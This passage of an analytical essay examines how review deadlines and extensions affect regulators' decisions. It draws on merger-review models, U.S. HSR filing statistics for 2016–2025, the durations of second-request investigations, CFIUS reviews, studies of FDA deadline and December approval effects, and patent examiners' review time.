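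Carpenter and Grimmer represent a deadline as a bonus the regulator receives if she approves a drug in time. The bonus lowers the barrier to approval before the deadline, and the barrier jumps back up afterwards. They prove that a larger bonus never slows an approval and never reduces the chance of approving a bad drug. The regulator approves nothing for a while after the deadline, so approvals fall into two groups, and approval times can become less predictable even as the average time falls.

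The size of these effects is hard to predict. In their simulations with a deadline at 26 time units, the expected approval time was 75.8 units with a bonus of 0.5 and 11.4 with a bonus of 10. The error rate hardly changed among small bonuses or among large ones, but it rose steeply as the bonus went from 11 to 13. An official who tried a small bonus first could easily conclude that deadlines do no harm.

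The model assumes that approval is irreversible or costly to reverse, that the regulator is fully rational and that nobody reacts strategically to the deadline. Its most important assumption for extendable windows is that only an approval earns the bonus. If an extension also counts as meeting the deadline, the reviewer can extend a doubtful case instead of lowering her standard of proof. The deadline then probably causes fewer bad approvals and more unnecessary extensions.

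A missed deadline may also lose its force. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) point out in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* that the FDA has far less reason to hurry once a drug has passed its target date, because that drug can no longer count towards the annual goal. They found evidence of bunching just before the deadlines. An extension that ends on a second date restores some of the pressure.

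### How companies use the clock

The applications a reviewer receives depend partly on how companies expect her to decide. In their model of regulatory error, Carpenter and Ting argue that this can make errors rarer or more common, since a strict regulator may discourage weak applications while a lenient one attracts them.

A company could hide a doubtful case among decoys. Suppose the staff can investigate twenty cases a year and twenty doubtful ones normally arrive. If the company files sixty more that look just as doubtful, each case has only a one-in-four chance of being investigated. The fee and the sworn statement discourage this in merger law, but software agents could generate notices at almost no cost. A company could also file when it expects the staff to be busy. This works best against a fixed window, since a reviewer who can extend may hold the case until the rush is over.

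Companies can also withhold facts as a tactic. *Tactical Dilatory Practice in Litigation* (Ormosi, 2011) examines 214 European mergers from 1999 to 2009 in which the Commission required changes. In 40 of them, the companies' failure to supply information stopped the clock, for an average of 33 working days. In the GE/AGFA case of 2003, the clock stopped two days after the review began and restarted in June. The companies offered remedies on 2 July, but the clock stopped again on 7 July because they had not answered another request. They supplied the information more than four months later, together with a better offer, and the Commission cleared the deal in December without opening Phase II.

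Ormosi argues that this kind of delay can benefit society by giving companies time to prepare an adequate remedy and avoiding a longer investigation. He finds this benefit only for suspensions in Phase I. The case reports show that companies answered late, but not whether they were stalling or just had a lot of files to search.

Notification rules can also draw information out of companies. Choe and Shekhar (2009), in *Compulsory or Voluntary Pre-merger Notification?*, compare a compulsory system with Australia's voluntary system at the time. In their model, only the companies know how much they will gain and whether the merger will harm the public. Under voluntary notification, only companies with a harmful merger and little to gain from it notify, and they do so only some of the time. They prefer a negotiated settlement to the risk of a challenge after closing. The regulator investigates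 some unnotified mergers, enough to keep this risk real.

The voluntary system saves the cost of filing and reading notifications of harmless deals. In Choe and Shekhar's numerical examples, these savings outweigh what the regulator loses by negotiating less often before closing. But Choe and Shekhar assume that an investigation reveals everything about a merger and that a court which rules against it can unwind it with no lasting harm to the public. The El Paso case shows that the second assumption can be badly wrong. *Optimal pre-merger notification mechanisms* proposes a mixed system, with voluntary notification for small deals, for countries that cap the fine for failing to notify.

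### How reviewers use the clock

An extension puts pressure on companies even if the reviewer doesn't intend it to. *Early Settlement and Errors in Merger Control* (Garrod and Lyons, 2011) models companies that offer in Phase I to sell some assets so that the agency will let them keep the rest. Let *z* be the value of the assets they ask to keep beyond the safe amount. The agency's first estimate of the safe amount can be wrong by up to *s* in either direction. The agency accepts the offer if the companies would keep no more than this estimate. Otherwise the case goes to Phase II, which reveals the true safe amount but causes a delay that costs the companies *K*.

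In the simplest case, every error up to *s* is equally likely and each extra dollar of assets brings a dollar of profit. The companies' best offer is then *z* = (*s* − *K*)/2, unless *K* is so large that they make an offer certain to succeed. Suppose *s* is $10 million. If delay costs $4 million, they ask to keep $3 million too much, and the agency allows some harm whenever it accepts. If delay costs $20 million, they give up $5 million in assets they could safely have kept.

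The offer is exactly right only when *K* equals *s*. An extension should therefore be just long enough to discourage companies from exploiting a rough first look. Delay costs vary so much between companies that no single length suits them all. Lyons and Medvedev, in *Bargaining over Remedies in Merger Regulation*, also find built-in biases towards excessive remedies in some circumstances and deficient ones in others.

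Data on European settlements fit part of the model. Garrod and Lyons found that a case was more likely to go to Phase II when delay cost the companies less and the agency's evidence was less certain. They couldn't observe errors directly, so they inferred them from the model. Their later paper, *Early Settlement in European Merger Control*, found that the Commission's resources did not always affect early settlement in the same direction, which raised doubts about the Commission's efficiency when it had many cases.

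Some reviewers may deliberately use delay to win concessions. If delay costs a company $200,000 a day and an investigation could last another 270 days, the company would give up as much as $54 million to close its deal today, even if it were sure of eventual clearance. A limit of 60 more days would reduce this to $12 million.

Reviewers may also take too long because somebody else pays for the delay. Suppose the evidence from day *t* of an investigation is worth $900,000/*t* to the public, and each day of delay costs $30,000. The reviewer should stop on day 30, when the day's evidence is worth as much as the delay costs. If she bears only a tenth of that cost, she will continue until day 300. Without a time limit, she can also put off the case whenever another one has a nearer deadline.

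An outer limit on the delay helps with both problems if the action can go ahead when the reviewer hasn't decided by then. But it brings back the deadline errors in Carpenter and Grimmer's model, and without a stop-the-clock rule, companies benefit from answering the reviewer's questions slowly.

A requirement to give written reasons affects each extension separately. A reviewer who has to state which question is still open and which answer would change her decision has to do a rough version of the stopping calculation. In the interview example, she could easily justify extending at a one-in-three suspicion, but at 5 percent she would have to write that she was waiting for three complaints in a row.

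Requiring a reviewer to give reasons also makes it easier for a court to check its decisions. Garrod and Lyons assume that the Commission must base its decisions on evidence it has collected, because judges would be unlikely to accept a generous offer as a sign of guilt. Companies can then offer concessions without giving the Commission grounds to demand more. A reviewer who never has to explain an extension could treat the same offer as a reason to prolong the wait.

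However, writing reasons takes time, and a reviewer may be right to worry before she can say exactly why. If an explanation takes two days to write, she will let some doubtful cases through to avoid writing it. Requiring only a short form for a brief first extension, and full reasons for a longer one, would make this less common.

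## What agency records show

Annual counts from the American agencies show how often reviewers extend a merger's waiting period, and law firms estimate how long the extensions last. Nobody knows how many harmful deals pass the initial review, although the choice between a long wait and a short, extendable one depends heavily on that number.

### Ten years of American merger filings

The table gives the main counts from the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Fiscal years run from October to September. "Eligible deals" are those in which the agencies had the power to issue a second request. This excludes, for example, deals whose notices the companies withdrew before the waiting period began.

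| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Eligible deals | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Early terminations requested | Early terminations granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 1,772 | 54 | 3.0% | 1,374 | 1,102 |
| 2017 | 2,052 | 1,992 | 51 | 2.6% | 1,552 | 1,220 |
| 2018 | 2,111 | 2,028 | 45 | 2.2% | 1,500 | 1,170 |
| 2019 | 2,089 | 2,030 | 61 | 3.0% | 1,507 | 1,107 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 1,580 | 48 | 3.0% | 1,133 | 861 |
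| 2021 | 3,520 | 3,413 | 66 | 1.9% | 2,124 | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 3,029 | 47 | 1.6% | 1,345 | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 1,735 | 37 | 2.1% | 780 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 1,973 | 59 | 3.0% | 858 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 1,944 | 41 | 2.1% | 911 | 265 |

In fiscal 2025 the agencies opened a first inquiry into 189 of the 1,944 eligible deals, or 9.7 percent. A&O Shearman puts the ten-year average at 11.1 percent. The agencies issued second requests in 41 of the 189 deals, about one in five.

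Agencies scrutinize large deals far more often than small ones. Of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion in fiscal 2025, ten led to a first inquiry and four to a second request. The 542 deals worth less than $300 million also led to four second requests. It may still be unsafe for Congress to give small deals a shorter wait, because a small deal can do serious harm in a local market. In November 2023 the FTC sued to stop a Californian hospital group, John Muir Health, from taking full ownership of a medical centre for $142.5 million, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024*. The group dropped the deal a month later.

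The agencies took enforcement action against 18 deals in fiscal 2025, and companies had reported 16 of them under the Act. Those 16 were about eight in every thousand reported deals, which is close to the lower of the two rates of harmful deals assumed in the last section's break-even table, ten and fifty per thousand. The true rate would be higher if the agencies miss many harmful deals, and lower if some of the 16 would have done no harm.

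### The surge of 2021

A reviewer whose staff stays the same size has to extend a smaller share of cases when more arrive, or its queue will grow without limit. Companies reported 57 deals in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and 575 in November 2021. In fiscal 2021 they reported 3,520, 69 percent more than in fiscal 2019, but second requests rose only from 61 to 66.

ComplexDiscovery, a trade site, takes this as a sign that the agencies' capacity, their priorities or the complexity of the cases may limit the number of second requests. If the agencies had kept their 2019 rate, they would have issued about 103 second requests in fiscal 2021 and 91 in 2022. They issued 66 and 47, about 80 fewer over the two years. If limited capacity fully explains the difference, about 80 deals closed without the thorough investigation they would have received in 2019.

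But 2019 was a busy year for second requests, and at the 2018 rate the shortfall is only about 30. The agencies issued 45 second requests in 2018, 61 in 2019, 59 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, though they received roughly the same number of filings in each of those years. So the count can change by a third or more for reasons unrelated to the number of filings.

The first inquiries are better evidence that capacity mattered. A&O Shearman reports that the agencies opened them in 9.6 percent of eligible deals in fiscal 2022, almost the same share as in 2025. There were far more deals in 2022, so that share amounted to about 290 inquiries, compared with 189 in 2025. Only 16 percent of the 2022 inquiries led to a second request, compared with 22 percent in 2025 and 32 percent in 2024. The agencies seem to have kept up with the first inquiries but not with the investigations that follow, which take more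 work.

The FTC's numbers fit this account. It issued 23 second requests in fiscal 2020, 43 in 2021 and 25 in 2022, although filings in 2022 were still far above normal. Extended reviews last most of a year, so many of the 43 must still have been occupying its staff in 2022. The Justice Department's numbers are harder to explain this way. It issued 25, 23 and 22 in those years, so it didn't issue more even at the start of the surge, when its staff should have been no busier than before.

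The rival explanation is that the extra deals were mostly harmless. A boom in deals brings in many financial buyers, including newly formed companies with no existing business, and a buyer that doesn't compete with its target rarely raises antitrust concerns. In fiscal 2025, 437 eligible deals had a buyer with no sales figures to report, a group that includes newly formed companies. Those deals led to 11 first inquiries and no second requests. If most of the 1,400 extra deals in 2021 were of this kind, even careful reviewers with plenty of time would have issued about the same number of second requests as before.

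Deal sizes are weak evidence in the other direction. The share of deals worth at least $1 billion rose from 13.3 percent in 2019 to 16.9 percent in 2021, and the number of such deals roughly doubled. In fiscal 2025, deals of that size were twice as likely as smaller ones to draw a second request. However, a new investment fund can also spend a billion dollars, so this evidence isn't conclusive. Reviewers' heavy workloads probably explain part of the low number in 2022, but the published counts are too coarse to determine how much.

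Each merger filing brings in a fee, so rising filings don't have to cause a shortage of reviewers. Companies paid $564 million in fees in fiscal 2025, after a 2022 law raised the charges for large deals. That was more than the $462 million the two agencies spent on all their antitrust work that year, which was down from $511 million the year before. Whether more filings lead to more staff depends on how much Congress lets the agencies spend.

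### How the agencies coped

The agencies suspended early termination in February 2021. Until then it had been the normal outcome for a harmless deal, and they had granted it for 1,107 of the deals reported in 2019, more than half. They granted none of the 780 requests made with fiscal 2023 filings.

During the suspension, reviewers could still lengthen the American waiting period but no longer shortened it. The resulting delay depends on how much time early termination would have saved, which the annual reports don't give. If it saved ten days for each of 1,107 deals, a year's suspension added about 11,000 deal-days of delay, about two-thirds of what 61 second requests would add at nine months each. The true figure may be lower, since early termination doesn't help a buyer that is still waiting for financing or for a foreign regulator.

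In return, staff no longer had to finish reviewing a harmless deal before its thirty days were up. This was a reasonable trade in 2021, when filings had doubled in a year. But companies reported only 1,805 deals in fiscal 2023, fewer than in 2019. The agencies had called the suspension temporary, yet it lasted until early 2025, and workload can't explain its last two years.

The total of 265 grants for fiscal 2025 filings understates the recovery, because grants resumed only after nearly half the year had passed. The suspension ended in February, but Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* dates the return of early termination to March. If companies requested it evenly across that year's filings, about 470 requests came with notices from March onwards, and the agencies granted a little over half of them, compared with 73 to 80 percent before the suspension. Dechert also finds that grants remain well below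 historical norms.

The FTC's second response, announced in August 2021, was to send companies a standard letter when it could not finish investigating their deal before the waiting period expired. In it, the FTC told them that the investigation remained open and that they would close at their own risk. The FTC gained no new power, since the Act already let it sue at any time, but it did alert companies that its silence might not mean the staff were satisfied.

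A letter of this kind could help if it led a company to postpone merging its factories and computer systems, since the deal would then be cheaper to reverse. But a company with a harmless deal would get the same warning and might needlessly put off useful investments. The FTC's annual tables have no column for the letters, so they don't show how many companies received one or how often the agency later finished its investigation.

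The FTC also asked Congress to lengthen the waiting period. Thirty more days would have helped with the busiest month. Companies reported 575 deals in November 2021 and 279 in December, so with sixty days to review each notice, staff could have spread the work evenly over the two months, at about 427 deals a month. The extra time would have helped much less with a surge that lasted two years, because it would not have added staff.

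The longer wait would also have applied to all 1,944 eligible deals in fiscal 2025, and thirty extra days for each comes to about 58,000 days of delay in total. The year's 41 second requests would cause about a fifth of that delay if each added nine months.

### How long extended reviews last

The FTC's annual tables don't include the length of second-request investigations, so the usual figures come from law firms that advise merging companies. Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) covers second requests that either an agency or the companies have made public. Dechert counts a smaller group that it calls "significant" investigations, and measures from the announcement of a deal to the end of the investigation. Both firms stop counting when an agency decides whether to sue, so neither average includes time in court.

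Akin's average for the length of investigations was regularly below eight months before 2015. It stayed above twelve months for most of 2025, and Akin called that year's average the highest in about thirty years. The average peaked at 13.1 months in the third quarter, and Akin put the average for investigations that closed with no agency action at 14.6 months. In the first half of 2026 the overall average fell to 9.1 months, with 9.9 months for investigations that ended with an agency press release and 8.2 months for those that ended without one.

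Dechert found that merger investigations lasted an average of 12.3 months in 2025, up from 11.3 in 2024. It reported an average of 9.9 months for the first half of 2026 and 10.1 months for the first three quarters (*DAMITT Q3 2026*, 2026).

The two series agree closely, but they are not independent. Dechert's 16 investigations for 2025 were eight settlements, five lawsuits, two closing statements and one abandoned deal, all outcomes that an agency had made public. Akin's press-release figure covers much the same cases. Many investigations end without a public announcement, and these are the most likely to be missing from both series. The agencies issued 41 second requests in fiscal 2025, and by mid-2026 they had published press releases on the outcomes of 14.

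Agency announcements can overstate how often merger investigations end in a lawsuit or an abandoned deal, because they leave out investigations that close quietly. In 2024, 14 of the 17 outcomes that the agencies announced were lawsuits or abandoned deals (82 percent). Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2025) found at least 23 more investigations that ended with the deal closing and no press release. Including those 23 lowers the share to 35 percent.

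An extension can change a deal even when the agency announces no remedy. Akin describes two bank mergers in 2022 in which the companies disclosed agreements with the Justice Department to sell parts of the business, although the Department had announced neither. Even so, the known outcomes give a rough idea of how often an extension matters. For the first half of 2026, Akin lists seven settlements, two abandoned deals and seven that closed without a public remedy. With outcomes this varied, the extension doesn't seem to be a waste of time.

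The fall in 2026 is real in both series, but its size is uncertain. Both firms average the length of investigations that ended in a given period, so clearing old cases raises the average, as it did with the White House reviews. Most of Dechert's 2025 cases began under the previous administration, and one of them, Safran's purchase of a business from RTX, lasted more than 23 months.

Counting by the year of announcement creates the opposite error, because the quick cases finish first. By the end of 2025, Dechert had counted three completed investigations of deals announced that year, averaging 9.3 months. Six months later it had counted twelve, averaging 9.8 months. The average will probably rise again when the slowest cases end.

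Akin credits the Trump administration's efforts to streamline reviews. A halt in lawsuits would explain little of the decline. The investigations that led to lawsuits in 2024 took 13.4 months on average, at least two months longer than the others, but only five of that year's 40 known investigations ended in a lawsuit, so removing them would shorten the average by about a week. Akin also found that reviews got shorter for every type of outcome. Something specific to the Justice Department probably contributed, because its average was 8.0 months in the first half of 2026, compared with 10.4 at the FTC. Its new fast track for second requests can't be the cause, because the Department announced it only in July.

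These figures also don't show who caused the delay. The time from announcement to conclusion includes the weeks before the companies file, the initial thirty days, the months they spend answering the second request and any extra time they grant the agency by contract. The average rises by the same amount whether a company takes five months to search its files or the agency takes five months to read them.

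### Phases and suspensions in Europe

Dechert counted 359 Phase I decisions by the European Commission in 2025, of which nine, or 2.5 percent, required the companies to fix a problem. The Commission cleared both of the year's Phase II cases without conditions. Extended reviews have become rarer in Europe, where Dechert counted an average of 23 significant investigations a year from 2016 to 2020 and 13 a year from 2021 to 2025.

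Those two cases took 15.5 months on average from announcement to decision, including 7.1 months of formal review. The basic limits for the two phases add up to 115 working days, or a little over five months, so extensions, suspensions and holidays added nearly two more. The Commission stopped the clock in both cases and agreed an extension with the companies in one.

In 2024 the Phase II average was 22.5 months, but Korean Air's purchase of Asiana lasted 39.5 months. Without that case, the average was 18.2 months. Averages based on two or five cases a year can't establish a trend, and the spread within a year may be more useful to a company planning a deal. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the Commission finished one Phase I case with remedies in about 4.8 months and another in 11.4.

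Even in a quick case, much of the time passes before filing. Carlyle, an investment firm, signed a deal in October 2025 to buy BASF's coatings business and filed the deal for review about five months later, in April 2026. The formal review then took 35 working days, with no extension.

Across the authorities covered by A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?*, unconditional Phase I clearances averaged 18 working days in 2025, and conditional ones averaged 66.

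### Foreign investment reviews

CFIUS extends its reviews far more often than the merger agencies do. According to its annual report to Congress for 2023, 128 of 233 full notices (55 percent) went on to the second-stage investigation. Parties withdrew 57 notices and refiled most of them.

Several features of the system raise this share, besides the automatic investigation of some state-controlled buyers. Parties that expect no objection often don't file, and others use a shorter form with a thirty-day assessment, so the count leaves out many easy cases. If the parties withdraw and refile a deal, it can appear as two notices and two investigations, so the totals overstate the number of separate deals.

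Even allowing for this, the first 45 days can't screen cases the way the American merger wait does. More than half of all cases go to the next stage, so a party should plan for ninety days from the start, and the short initial period saves much less time than it would if extensions were rare. A longer first period might let the Committee finish some of these cases without an investigation, but it would also delay the 45 percent that now end at the first stage.

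### The harmful deals that passed

All of these records start with a notice, so they omit deals that were never reported. In fiscal 2025 companies sent the agencies 31 "corrective" filings for deals they had already closed without the required notice. The number of companies that never filed at all is unknown.

Companies can also file misleading notices. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it had altered documents in its merger filings, withheld others and sometimes not filed at all. The case is still pending. If the allegations are true, the agencies' figures include deals that staff let through after reading altered documents.

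The most important gap concerns deals that staff examined in good faith but wrongly allowed to proceed. The annual tables do not distinguish a merger that received no second request and then raised prices from a harmless one. This makes the surge hard to interpret, because second requests would show the same small rise under both explanations, and only the number of harmful deals that closed in 2021 and 2022 would differ.

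A lawsuit by others shows that they disagreed with the agency, but not who was right. For example, in 2026 the Justice Department closed its eight-month investigation of Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, saying the deal would strengthen competition in streaming. A group of state attorneys general then sued to block the merger.

The agencies could measure how often they miss harmful deals by following prices and output for a few years after a sample of the deals they let through. It would be better to start with the deals that drew a first inquiry but no second request, of which there were about 148 in fiscal 2025. Staff had seen enough in those deals to look closer and then decided against an extension, so mistakes are probably more common there than among the 1,755 that nobody questioned. A purely random sample would be less efficient, because if one passed deal in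 a hundred is harmful, a sample of a hundred would contain only one on average, and a bad result could easily be chance. The agencies would still need a smaller random sample of the deals nobody questioned, to find harmful deals that staff missed at the start.

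## Studies of what deadlines do to reviewers' decisions

Agencies rarely learn whether a merger they allowed did harm, but drug regulators get some feedback. After the FDA approves a drug, doctors, patients and manufacturers report side effects, and sometimes the agency adds a warning or the drug leaves the market. Researchers can therefore compare the safety records of drugs that staff approved shortly before a deadline with those of other approved drugs.

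### The FDA's user-fee deadlines

The thirty-day wait before a drug trial, during which the FDA can impose a clinical hold, comes years before the drug goes on sale. The FDA has a separate deadline for deciding on the company's application to market the drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that help to fund the reviews, and in return the FDA aims to decide nine in ten applications on time. The deadline for most drugs was twelve months at first and ten months after 1997. It is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments or treat a disease that has no satisfactory treatment.

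The FDA's deadlines for drug applications are goals for reaching a decision, which can be a rejection. No law requires the agency to meet them, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out. If a deadline passes, the drug is not automatically approved, and the application waits. Pink Sheet's *Avoiding Drug Review Limbo* reports that industry executives wanted the FDA to announce a new target date in such cases.

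Staff still have strong reasons to decide on time. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) reports that if the agency missed too many goals, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its reviewers. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, but the fees also paid for more staff, so the deadlines may not have caused the whole drop.

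The FDA can extend a review deadline only if the company submits a major amendment to its application, such as the report of a new clinical trial. The agency can then add three months, once. In the early years, the amendment had to arrive in the last three months before the deadline. A review with a ten-month goal could run to thirteen months if the company sent a new trial report in month nine. The FDA can't add the time just because its staff are unsure, but a reviewer could in principle ask the company for a large new analysis, which might qualify as a major amendment.

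### Drugs approved just before a deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) covers 313 drugs that the FDA approved under these deadlines. The agency was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as it would otherwise have been. Economists call this clustering of decisions before a deadline "bunching".

Of the 97 drugs that the FDA approved in those two months, seven later left the market for safety reasons, compared with four of the other 216. After adjustment for other differences between the drugs, the odds of a safety withdrawal were an estimated 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved near a deadline, and the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, were 4.4 times as high.

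The first of these estimates is based on only eleven withdrawals. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be slight or very large. If two of the seven withdrawn drugs in the near-deadline group belonged in the other group, the withdrawal rates would be 5.3 percent near a deadline and 2.8 percent at other times, instead of 7.2 and 1.9 percent.

How each drug was classified therefore mattered a great deal, and the FDA found that some had been misclassified. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and two colleagues wrote to the journal, and Carpenter replied with new figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a black-box warning or were withdrawn, compared with 5 percent of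 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" warnings but said that many were missing from the FDA's own records too.

The correction cut the ratio between the two groups' rates from more than four to about three. The corrected rates correspond to about 13 of 88 drugs in one group and 11 of 226 in the other. If deadlines made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, but something else about the drugs could explain it.

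The 2011 follow-up, printed in 2012, had a better test of the bunching. Carpenter and new colleagues used 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the agency was to approve a still-pending drug in each month of review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and nearly twelve times as likely as in month eight. Before 1992, month six had no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in month twelve while the deadline was twelve months, and approval in month ten became much more likely once the deadline moved to ten months. It is hard to think of anything except the deadline that would move the peak this way.

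Carpenter and colleagues analyzed safety outcomes for 337 drugs, controlling for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. If 2 percent of other drugs are withdrawn, this implies a withdrawal rate of about 12 percent for the deadline group, well above the 7 percent in the 2008 data. The exact figure is unreliable because so few drugs were withdrawn.

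They think the harm comes from hurried work at the end of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's Inspector General, FDA staff complained about a rush to finish labels. Drugs under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs from before 1992. Drugs approved just before a deadline seem to have gone before a committee even less often, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

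### The FDA's answer and the state of the dispute

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli commented on the follow-up in *Time Enough for Safety*. They object that it leaves out obvious confounding variables and still contains clear data errors. When they corrected the data and added variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Carpenter and his colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

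Priority status could be a confounding variable, if priority drugs are both riskier and more likely to win approval near their deadlines. Schick, Miller and colleagues found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017) that priority drugs and drugs that already carried a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have serious problems later. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, quotes their explanation that "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable" in drugs for serious conditions. But Carpenter's follow-up had controlled for priority status, and its results for warnings and withdrawals were similar for priority and standard drugs.

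Schick and his colleagues, who include FDA officials, also concluded in 2017 that most of the review information they could easily quantify did not predict later problems. If staff can't see a problem in the application, another month with the same documents won't reveal it, so neither a longer deadline nor an extension would have helped. But this conclusion doesn't cover discussions about how strongly to word a label, which are hard to quantify and which Carpenter thinks staff cut short.

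Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 act. This result may still be consistent with Carpenter's, because such a comparison could easily miss a harmful deadline effect. On his corrected figures, the deadline drugs raise the overall rate of serious problems from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. In a comparison of 300 drugs from before 1992 with 300 from after, a difference of that size would more often than not fail to be statistically significant. The extra staff funded by the fees may also have improved the reviews that did not end in a rush.

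Other data give Carpenter some support. Patient Care Online summarises a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. After approval, 71 of them had a total of 123 safety events, and events were significantly more common among drugs approved near a deadline. Only three of the events were withdrawals, so this evidence is mainly about warnings.

Comparisons between drugs approved near a deadline and drugs approved at other times have a weakness because they include only drugs that the FDA eventually approved. Suppose two drugs with ten-month deadlines both show an unclear side effect. The FDA approves one in month ten. It turns the other down that month, the company answers its objections, and the FDA approves the drug in month twenty with a stronger label. Only the first drug counts as a deadline approval. Some of the difference in safety may then come from the second drug's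 extra round of review, which worked like an extension, rather than from haste in the first round.

The bunching is well established because it moved when the deadline did. The safety effect is plausible but unsettled, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its size. Schick's results show that the estimate depends on how researchers code a few drugs. They don't show that the effect is zero, because the sample has only two dozen serious problems, and adding many control variables would make any estimate too uncertain to be significant. Both sides also had a stake in the result, since FDA staff were defending their agency's work and Carpenter was defending his own paper.

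The main lesson for merger review and similar waiting periods is that a deadline can change decisions even when nothing is allowed without the reviewer's approval. FDA staff could have let the date pass without approving anything, but lateness was visible at once, while a bad approval might not show for years. Under American merger law, where a deal can go ahead if the reviewer doesn't act in time, a hurried reviewer can wrongly allow a merger just by letting the time run out.

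Based on his first study, Carpenter suggested that drug safety might improve under a "more flexible" approval procedure, according to the Harvard Gazette. The FDA has since tried shorter deadlines instead, in a pilot programme that promises some companies a decision in one to two months. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calls these timelines "unnecessarily and dangerously short". The older studies are of limited use for judging the pilot, because they cover deadlines of six to twelve months, and reviewing a full application in one month is a very different task.

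### Year-end and month-end approvals

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that drug approvals bunch at the end of the month and the end of the year, although no drug law mentions these dates. They collected 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from European countries, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December had 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent in the other countries, compared with the roughly 8 percent it would have if approvals were spread evenly. Regulators also approved about 50 percent more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in either of the earlier ten-day periods.

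Formal targets can't explain the December peak in approvals, because they differ between countries. The target for a standard review is 300 days in the United States, 210 in the European Union and 360 in Japan. The FDA reports its output by a budget year that ends in September, so trying to look productive in the annual figures would not produce a December peak either. Approvals rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not abroad, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. Cohen and her colleagues conclude that staff finish pending work before a natural break.

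In American and European data, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported side effects than others for the same disease and year. The result was similar for drugs approved at the end of a month. More popular drugs collect more reports, but the effect remained in the American data after controlling for market size. December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or the way they act on the body, which suggests that regulators were not keeping their hardest cases for that month. Companies did not seem to be aiming for a lenient December either, since drugs whose application dates made them due then were no less safe than others.

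The safety estimates are less solid than the calendar pattern. With the full set of controls, the American estimate for December is barely statistically significant, while the European one is clearer. Each observation is a drug paired with a disease, so a drug that treats four diseases counts four times, which may make the results look more precise than they are. Side-effect reports also record what doctors, patients and companies suspected, and many real side effects never reach the database.

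There is some evidence that crowding matters. In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, drugs approved in December had about 10 percent more reported side effects each in the United States, and the European figure was similar. The effect is small compared with the shortage of staff in a real backlog, but it fits the view that reviewers work less carefully when many cases need a decision in the same few weeks.

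Cohen and colleagues also estimate how many deaths rushed review causes. American and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug has about 1,200 reports. A fifth more would be about 18,500 extra reports. If 7.6 percent of those involve a death, as in the American data, rushed review causes about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raise the figure to as much as 9,000. These estimates assume that the rush caused every extra report and that the drug caused every reported death. They also leave out any benefit patients got from earlier access, which Cohen and colleagues admit they can't measure. If regulators are generally too cautious, a hasty approval could even be an improvement.

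One of the two remedies they propose is a cap that would stop a regulator from approving more drugs in a month than twice the average of the previous eleven months. By their figures, the cap would have very little effect in the United States, where December averages just under twice as many approvals as other months. It would have far more effect abroad, where December averages nearly three times as many.

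The other is a "holding tank", in which some of the drugs approved in a busy period would wait for a final check in early January before going on sale. This is an automatic extension, triggered by the calendar instead of a reviewer's doubt. A hurried reviewer may be the person least likely to notice that she needs more time, which is a good argument for taking the choice away from her. But the scheme would also delay good drugs, and it could fail if the staff who check the drugs in January are overloaded too. Reviewers who know that a second check is coming might also take less care over the first.

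### How much time an examiner has

Patent offices provide a cleaner test of how reviewers' time affects their decisions. An American patent application waits a long time, but the examiner spends only about 19 hours on it on average. Because these hours are separate from the length of the wait, researchers can study what happens when a reviewer has less time for each case.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, studied how patent examiners' decisions change after promotions, each of which reduces the hours allotted per application. After promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through a series of promotions, so differences between strict and lenient examiners could not explain the result. According to IPWatchdog's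 *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), their data covered 1.4 million applications.

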